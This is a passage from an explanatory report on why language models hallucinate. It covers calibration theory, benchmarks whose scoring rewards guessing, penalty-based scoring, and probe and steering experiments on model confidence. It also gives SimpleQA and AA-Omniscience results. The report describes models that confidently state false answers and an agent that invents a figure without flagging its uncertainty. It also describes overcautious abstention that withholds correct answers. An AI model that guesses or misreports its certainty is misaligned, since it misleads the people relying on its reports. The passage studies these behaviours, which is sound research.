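The calibration in the theorem concerns the probabilities a model assigns to whole texts, which is different from whether the answers it labels "90% sure" are right nine times in ten. A model can lose the first kind of calibration by abstaining and still state well-calibrated confidence in the answers it gives, so the theorem is not an argument against honest labels.

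Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether pretrained models are calibrated on the meaning of their answers, which is closer to what a reader needs. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers that had the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on four sets of mathematics and trivia questions, with models of very different sizes. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters.

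Their explanation is also about easy improvements. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from its most likely answer would lower its loss. It can learn to do this only if it can predict, before writing the first word, which answers it is likely to give. In mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, the answer emerges only at the end, and calibration was poor. Many post-trained models were also miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In one family of models, calibration was still fairly good after training on example dialogues but became much worse after further training on preferences.

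So if the analyst with the G7 memo repeatedly asked a purely pretrained model the same question about Italy, the variation in its answers would probably show how uncertain it was. She can't count on this with commercial chatbots, because they have gone through post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

In the example of the 100 birthdays, we knew that 20 were missing. Nobody knows how many facts are missing from a real training set, but we can estimate that number from the facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

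Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts without any pattern, where chance alone decides the right answer to each question. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" matters. With a million training examples, the term in N takes away nearly 12 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is only about 8%. With 100 million it is about 18%.

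The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that a model's output can't depend on answers absent from its training data. If we therefore treat those answers as chosen after training, any rule for judging them has an error rate of at least one half. Doubling one half gives one, so the whole missing share turns into errors.

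The result treats the facts that appear once in the training data as evidence of how many others never appeared. It does not mean that models get the once-only facts wrong. The supplement describes a calibrated method that remembers every fact in its training data, including those, and guesses only on the rest. Its error rate is still almost exactly the singleton rate, which also shows that the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

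Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024, without questions or abstentions. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested it on models small enough to control completely. They used 10,000 facts about films to train models that choose each word from the previous one alone. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the slope expected of perfectly calibrated models, but these models became less calibrated as the share of once-only facts rose, and the bound allows for miscalibration.

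They also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies and deliberately disturbed their calibration by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%, with little change in accuracy on direct questions. This fits the theory, since the model assigned more probability to familiar facts and less to uncertain ones. But in two versions of GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

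Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied so much between models that they relied only on its direction. Their test is also not fully independent of Kalai and Vempala, whom they thank for discussions and whose initials and affiliations match those of the paper's two listed reviewers.

### What the theorem leaves out

Several of the simplifications probably make the bound too low. Real training data contain errors, people phrase the same fact in many ways, and users ask questions unlike those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect each of these to add mistakes.

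Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. Few facts are as random as a birthday. If a model's training data lacks Italy's growth rate, it may still include those of France and Germany, and a guess near them will sometimes be right. The bound also weakens when there are few possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is at least 1, which makes the general formula useless, so the paper proves a separate result for multiple choice.

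Invented references to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. They are among the best-known failures of chatbots, yet authors, publishers and libraries mention the same publication many times, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue. That is reasonable, but it means that a high error rate can never count against the theory. Only a calibrated model that met the other assumptions and still made fewer errors than the minimum would contradict it.

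The theorem also treats a text as either valid or not, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers and journalists have argued that language models will always hallucinate. One argument, from computational complexity, is that some problems are too hard for any practical computer, so a system that answers them anyway will make mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must sometimes either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

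The preprint gives a counterexample to the claim that errors are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions these cover and said "I don't know" to everything else. Errors are therefore inevitable only for pretrained models that remain calibrated, and post-training can break that calibration.

The reply is logically sound, but the program is a poor substitute for a chatbot. It can detect exactly which questions it covers, while a general model has to estimate whether the answer it is about to give is reliable. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI points out that this can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. The counterexample shows that a model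 can avoid false answers by abstaining, but not how many useful answers a broad model would have to withhold.

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the word "hallucination" because he thinks it suggests a mind that has lost touch with reality. In his view, the model is guessing, as a student might in an exam. A student who has no idea who negotiated a treaty could write "John Smith" and very occasionally gain a point. Most students would be too embarrassed to do this, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model.

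The comparison fits invented birthdays and growth rates well. It fits pretraining less well, because cross-entropy loss penalizes a model that puts too much probability on the wrong continuation, which is why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. The guess becomes visible when the software picks one of the model's possible answers and prints it without the probabilities. Alexander says that pretraining rewards a correct guess and doesn't penalize a wrong one, but this describes right-or-wrong tests much better.

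Some errors are also not guesses in this sense. DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three in each of ten separate attempts, although the question contained all the information needed. Models process words as tokens rather than letters, and a related model that spelled the word out step by step got the right answer. A model can also repeat a popular misconception because its training data support it.

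### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

One aim of post-training is to reduce false answers, and it does, but many remain. Kalai and colleagues explain why by looking at the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A guess can score better on average than abstaining on any question with a right answer, because some answer must have a chance above zero of being right.

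They examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine, including SWE-bench, which tests models on real programming problems, gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could still get a lower mark than a fair answer with factual errors.

Results from two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. The researchers ran both models on all 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA.

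| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Plain accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's replies are false. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, GPT-5-mini is far ahead. When the researchers added an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

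This establishes that common scoring favours guessing, but not that it is why models guess, or how strong the incentive is. The paper has no experiment in which developers train the same model under different leaderboards. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and its release of GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can accept a slightly lower accuracy score for many fewer errors.

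### Penalties for wrong answers

An old remedy is to take marks off for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the correctness threshold. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it. This is zero when q = t, positive above and negative below, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The table gives the expected score for the three probabilities that stood for LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH in the report with 95 claims.

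| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Answer at 30% | Answer at 60% | Answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points under plain accuracy and loses 0.6 at a threshold of 0.75. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints the cost at 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, answering would pay from about 67%.)

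Exams have long used such penalties, and so have some evaluations of language models. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right threshold depends on the situation. A made-up meaning for an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bolder one under others. If the test states it, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers, which the preprint calls behavioural calibration. Developers can also use such penalties during training.

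The authors would add these instructions to the benchmarks that developers already care about. They doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much while the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

### Four models with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA in February 2026 on four leading models of the time to see whether stated penalties would change which version of a model looks better. They compared each model alone with the same model plus a simple check, in which the model answered twice independently and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise, the model abstained.

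Some runs left the scoring rule out of the instructions, as ordinary benchmarks do. Others stated it, with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points per error. The instructions presented the penalty as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Hidden, error costs 0 | Hidden, error costs 1 | Stated, error costs 0 | Stated, error costs 1 |
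|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows plain accuracy, which the check lowers for every model, so a developer who looked only at that column would drop the check. But the check also cut the error rate, which is the difference between the first two columns, from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. With stated scoring, the version with the check scored higher than the version without it at every penalty.

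At zero penalty, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The win there is therefore for the better of two attempts over a single attempt, and does not measure the effect of abstaining. The versions with the check also make extra calls to the model, and the researchers did not adjust for them.

Telling the models about a penalty of 1 helped even without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions had told it when answering was worthwhile. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, at least on SimpleQA,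 whose questions were chosen because earlier models found them hard.

### The cost of abstaining

A model that abstains often will withhold some right answers. The number varies by model, and the SimpleQA results allow a rough estimate. When GPT-5-mini was instructed to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. About 9% of those extra answers were right, so users had lost little when it abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when the scoring was hidden. Its accuracy rose by 9 points when it was instructed to guess, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the withheld answers would have been right. A user who wants leads to investigate might prefer to see all of them.

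The consistency check also removes some right answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about 10 per 100 questions, along with 19 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and this threshold is lower for the other three models. Someone preparing official statistics would readily accept losing those right answers, though someone collecting ideas for a quiz might not.

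Real users seldom state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, and different readers of the same report may need different ones. An agent working at a threshold of 0.75 would keep the HIGH claims and withhold the MEDIUM ones, even from a reader who would act on a 60% chance. If the agent instead gives both with accurate labels, each reader can apply their own threshold. This doesn't work for readers who ignore the labels, and Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from them.

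## Experiments inside models: does the model register that it does not know?

An agent can label its claims accurately only if the model's internal state differs between recalling a learned fact and making up a figure. When the agent wrote that the shop handles about 40,000 payment requests a day, its internal state may have contained a sign that the information was missing, which the agent left out of the text. That would be a failure of reporting, which better training might fix. If there was no such sign, the developer would have to rely on outside checks.

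### Probes and steering

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and passes the list through a few dozen layers, each of which updates it. Researchers call these numbers activations and can record them in any model whose files they have.

To build a probe, researchers ask a model many questions, record its activations as lists of numbers, and note which answers were right. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum predicts whether the answer is right. The weights define a direction, and answers are right more often when the activations lie further along it.

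Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. Researchers might average the activations from cases where the model states high confidence, subtract the average for cases where it states low confidence, and add a multiple of the difference while the model handles a new question. If its stated confidence rises, the direction given by that difference affects the output. A probe can't establish this, because it can detect information that the rest of the model doesn't use.

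If a model had only two activations, one that predicted accuracy and one that set stated confidence, the directions for accuracy and confidence would be at right angles. The confidence activation could then be high whatever the value of the accuracy activation. Researchers describe such angles by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

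### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open-weight models, which anyone can download, with seven or eight billion parameters each. They used four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. In one prompt, they asked the model only for an answer. In another, they asked it only to rate its confidence that it could answer correctly. They measured the model's accuracy on each question as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts.

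In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt asking for an answer never mentioned confidence. A separate probe predicted stated confidence even better. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, and Miao and Ungar report the same separation across all three models and four datasets.

Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the near-right angle between the accuracy and confidence directions is roughly what chance would produce. Miscalibration also explains some of the separation, because no single direction can predict both accuracy and stated confidence well if stated confidence hardly tracks accuracy. The more useful finding is that a weighted sum of activations predicts accuracy at all.

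Accuracy and confidence might still be connected across several directions, so Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%, so the separation is not quite complete.

Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65% without steering, and steering along the confidence direction moved it as low as 23% and as high as 99%. Miao and Ungar then used the probe to estimate accuracy on each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards that estimate. The table gives the results for mathematics, the only subject they report for this combined method.

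| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are reductions by a factor of about 3 to 11, a wider range than the four to seven in the paper's summary. Much of the reduction comes from the probe, which the researchers had fitted and adjusted on questions with known answers. The probe produced the number, and steering then made the model write it. The comparison also omits a baseline that assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy, which would bring ECE near zero too.

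The prompt also affects how closely the directions for high confidence and high accuracy align. They were partly aligned in some layers, with a cosine of up to 0.26, when the model only rated its confidence. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, they pointed partly against each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar hypothesize that activations linked to effort on hard problems raise stated confidence.

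The gap between activations and stated confidence also appears in a smaller model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, Google's four-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. Six probes on different parts of the model scored between 0.62 and 0.84. Even a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.70.

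### When the model computes its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the computation behind a model's stated confidence happens before anyone asks for it. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a model developed by Google DeepMind, where all six authors work.

The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and, further on, a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon. Activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so at the line break the model has no information that a request is coming.

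Steering at the line break still changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with low stated confidence into the run for one with high stated confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two questions with similar stated confidence had much less effect.

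To trace the route, they blocked individual tokens from drawing on others. In a short version of the prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control. Blocking the colon from drawing on the question and answer had no more effect than the control. This suggests that the model stores an assessment just after the answer and retrieves it later. This is probably not the only route, since most ratings did not change. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct link had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the words in between.

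The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Even with this extra information, stated confidence was no better at predicting whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

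Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They used two models with three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced each wrong answer in the model's response with the right one and measured how the model's preference for high ratings changed.

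They concentrated on cases where this preference fell sharply, so that the model favoured a high rating for its own mistake but not for the truth. They traced the connections that carried the difference and found a small circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing fewer than 1% of the model's connections eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. Many of the same components appeared across three sets of questions.

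A control experiment in Qwen tested what the circuit responds to. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", but the right answer was "politician". The researchers replaced the model's answers with the right ones, plausible wrong ones such as "priest", or unrelated ones such as "board game". Across the selected cases, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 points on their internal scale with the right answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong one and 8.7 with an unrelated one. The circuit thus seems to raise the rating of whatever answer the model has given, true or not. Only three of the circuit's ten most important components were also among the top ten for retrieving the answer.

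Stated confidence may still sometimes respond to truth. Zhao and colleagues set aside the cases in which the right answer raised confidence and analysed them separately, and none of the top ten components were the same. Their finding is therefore compatible with the stored assessment in Gemma. A model can assess how well an answer fits what it has learned and still be biased towards its own answers.

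Weakening the circuit improved calibration, lowering ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. But a standard statistical correction of Llama's stated confidence, fitted on half the questions and tested on the other half, reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing anything inside the model. The intervention strength that brought Llama's ECE down to 0.020 also gave a worse Brier score (0.161) than a weaker intervention did (0.146). The most likely explanation is that the stronger intervention also erased useful differences in confidence between right and wrong answers.

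### Does confidence affect whether a model answers?

A confidence signal could exist without affecting what a model does. To test this, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, borrowed a design from research on animals that can decline a test. They turned SimpleQA's questions into multiple choice with four options. Their experiment had four phases:

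1. The model answered 1,000 questions without an option to abstain, and the researchers measured its token probabilities and stated confidence.
2. The model saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.
3. The researchers steered confidence up or down.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly. In the second, it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its first-phase confidence, based on token probabilities, predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

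GPT-4o's choices about which questions to answer followed its token probabilities, but only loosely. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only slightly above its original 63.7%. About 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right, assuming it would have repeated its earlier answers. On a separate set of similar questions, its token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so a rule that followed them closely could have chosen much better which questions to answer. The instructions probably also made it overcautious, because they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

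The steering phase used Gemma 3 27B because outsiders cannot alter GPT-4o's activations. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for about two-thirds of this effect, and changes in how the model converted confidence into a decision accounted for about a quarter. This is good evidence that the steering direction affects abstention, but the direction may partly encode the choice to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers built it from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining.

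In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the threshold literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. Gemma's abstention rate barely changed under the same instructions until the threshold was very high, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

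Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's activations predicted correctness better than its outputs did. On these questions, probes of the activations just before the answer did slightly worse, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the token probabilities. They conclude that internal confidence, not privileged access to whether the answer is correct, drives abstention.

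### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

A model can be wrongly confident because it responds to the wrong cue. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked. They built an approximation of the model from units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They used this approximation to trace how the model reached an answer, then tested their account by changing features in the original model.

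Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in a language model that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it could find no definite record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

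The same thing can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that recognising a name can switch off the default refusal even when the model has no other information about the person.

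This may help explain the invented references that Kalai and colleagues' theory does not easily account for, since the author or subject is often familiar to the model when the publication is not. It could also affect the G7 memo, because Italy is a very familiar name, but that is weak evidence that the model has learned its growth rate for a given year.

The evidence comes from a few cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and other effects appeared only when features were activated far above their normal level. The mechanism is probably real but only part of how the model decides whether to answer.

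### What probes detect

Familiarity also makes some errors harder for probes to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides false answers into those with little learned connection to the subject and those that come from a strong but misleading association. Activations behind the first kind, which may include a guess about an obscure person, differ from those behind a true answer, while the second kind comes from much the same process as recalling a fact. On errors of the second kind, detection methods based on the activations of LLaMA models had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.69, which ranges from chance to modest. The paper concludes that the activations mainly reflect recall, not truth.

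The case that a model is failing to report its own uncertainty is strongest when it has learned little about the subject. Its activations may then show that recall has failed, even though it states a figure confidently. When a model repeats a popular misconception, its knowledge is wrong, so it could report its internal state perfectly and still mark the claim HIGH.

A probe can succeed without showing what it has detected. Miao and Ungar recorded the model's activations before it began its answer, so their accuracy probe could not have been checking a particular answer. It predicted which questions the model tends to get right, which a person might partly predict from the topic or the difficulty of the wording. On the G7 memo, such a probe might flag the question about Italy's growth rate as risky, but it couldn't determine whether 0.7% was right.

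The probe also learns from labels that researchers supply, so it may find a pattern that correlates with right answers but that the model never uses. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read confidence from Gemma's activations at places where steering had no effect. Miao and Ungar steered the model along the direction for stated confidence but not the one for accuracy, so they have not shown that the accuracy direction affects what the model writes.

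### From small open models to leading ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Some findings held up across that range. Zhao and colleagues found a similar circuit in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Kumaran and colleagues found signs of a stored assessment in models from three families. Miao and Ungar found that confidence directions taken from pretrained models also worked in the post-trained versions. In the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, these directions lowered average stated confidence from 88% to 11% or raised it to 96%.

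The numbers are less likely to carry over. Miao and Ungar leave open whether the near-right angles persist in larger models. A stronger model may state its confidence more accurately, which would leave less for a probe to add. It may also make fewer errors about obscure subjects, in which case a larger share of its remaining errors would come from misleading associations, which probes detect poorly. Outsiders cannot settle this, because developers of closed models do not normally let them record or change activations.

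Disruption experiments are also harder to interpret in models that reason at length before answering. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, the line break after the answer contained information about the model's confidence, but disrupting the information there had little visible effect, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information in many places.

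Nearly all the experiments used short questions with a single right answer. The agent's report on the lost logins contained an inference from log files and a prediction about speed, and no probe described here has been shown to work on claims like those. A developer with access to a leading model could start with a simpler case by having the model write memos full of figures and testing whether a probe finds the false figures better than the model's own labels do.

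## Benchmarks: how often models guess and how well stated confidence fits

Benchmarks require only a model's replies, so outsiders can run them on closed models too. Some benchmarks count how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Others collect a probability with each answer and compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct. The two kinds of test can rank the same models in opposite orders.

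### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the county that contained a farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

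The model has no search tool. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version, 1.1, came out in October 2026 and has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups and n is their total, then

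accuracy = c / n

net score = 100 × (c − i) / n

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to a correctness threshold of 0.5, but that penalty isn't in the instructions.

### What the hallucination rate measures

Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and 22 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 10. Of the 32 questions it did not get right, it answered 22 incorrectly instead of abstaining, so its hallucination rate is 22 / 32, or 69%. Of the 90 answers it gave, only 24% were wrong.

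The rate can differ greatly between models that make the same number of errors:

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| 78 | 22 | 0 | 100% | 22% |
| 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |

The second model correctly answered the ten questions the first one abstained on. It is more useful by ordinary standards, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% because it gave a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right. The third model has the lowest rate, even though most of its answers are false.

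The third row is close to a real result. In November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues call it more reliable than models that guess more, which is reasonable because those models have similar accuracy. When accuracies differ widely, the hallucination rate still measures the models' tendency to guess, but readers also need the accuracy to tell how many answers are wrong.

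### The models of autumn 2026

The table gives results for four models on version 1.1. "High" and "max" are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The figures for the two Gemini models and the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Numbers marked ≈ are calculated from the others, with partially correct replies treated as unanswered.

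| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 46 | 4% | ≈ 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 54 | 11% | ≈ 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈ 65% | 48 | 50% | ≈ 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 46 | ≈ 69% | ≈ 24% |

OpenAI's models also guess often. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October, and its November successors, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, had rates of 55% and 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rates Artificial Analysis reported in these launch articles range from 4% to 59%, though the figures for Claude Fable 5.1 imply a higher one.

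GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so its 59% rate does not mean that most of its answers are false. A model with that rate and 70% accuracy, for example, would get about 18 in 100 questions wrong, or one in five of those it answered.

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but they would be very different to work with. On 100 of these questions, Argon gives about 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones and leaves the rest unanswered, while Fable gives 68 right and 22 wrong. The scores tie because Fable's 20 extra errors offset its 20 extra right answers. If each error subtracted three points, Argon would score about 42 and Fable about 2, but with no penalty for errors, Fable would lead by 20 points.

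Argon therefore suits readers for whom errors would do serious harm, while Fable suits those who will check every answer anyway. Carbon's higher net score makes it a reasonable compromise, but the small gap between 46 and 48 could come from the choice of questions.

### A year of progress

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 scored above zero, the score a program would get by answering "I don't know" to every question. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. By October 2026 the best score was 54, on a revised set of questions that was slightly harder for most models.

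The hallucination rate alone doesn't show all of this progress. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 36% of all questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 has nearly the same rate, 50%, but gets only about 17% of the questions wrong because it answers many more correctly. Among the questions each model answered, the share it got wrong fell from about 46% to 21%.

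Developers' rankings also changed quickly. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. A year later, Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates and Anthropic's had the highest accuracy. The developer is therefore a poor guide to how often a new model will guess.

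Kalai and colleagues wanted the tests that developers already care about to include penalties for errors, and Artificial Analysis has partly done this. Its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Abstaining can therefore now improve a model's position on a prominent leaderboard, though this doesn't show that Google trained Argon with the leaderboard in mind.

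### Reasoning and abstention

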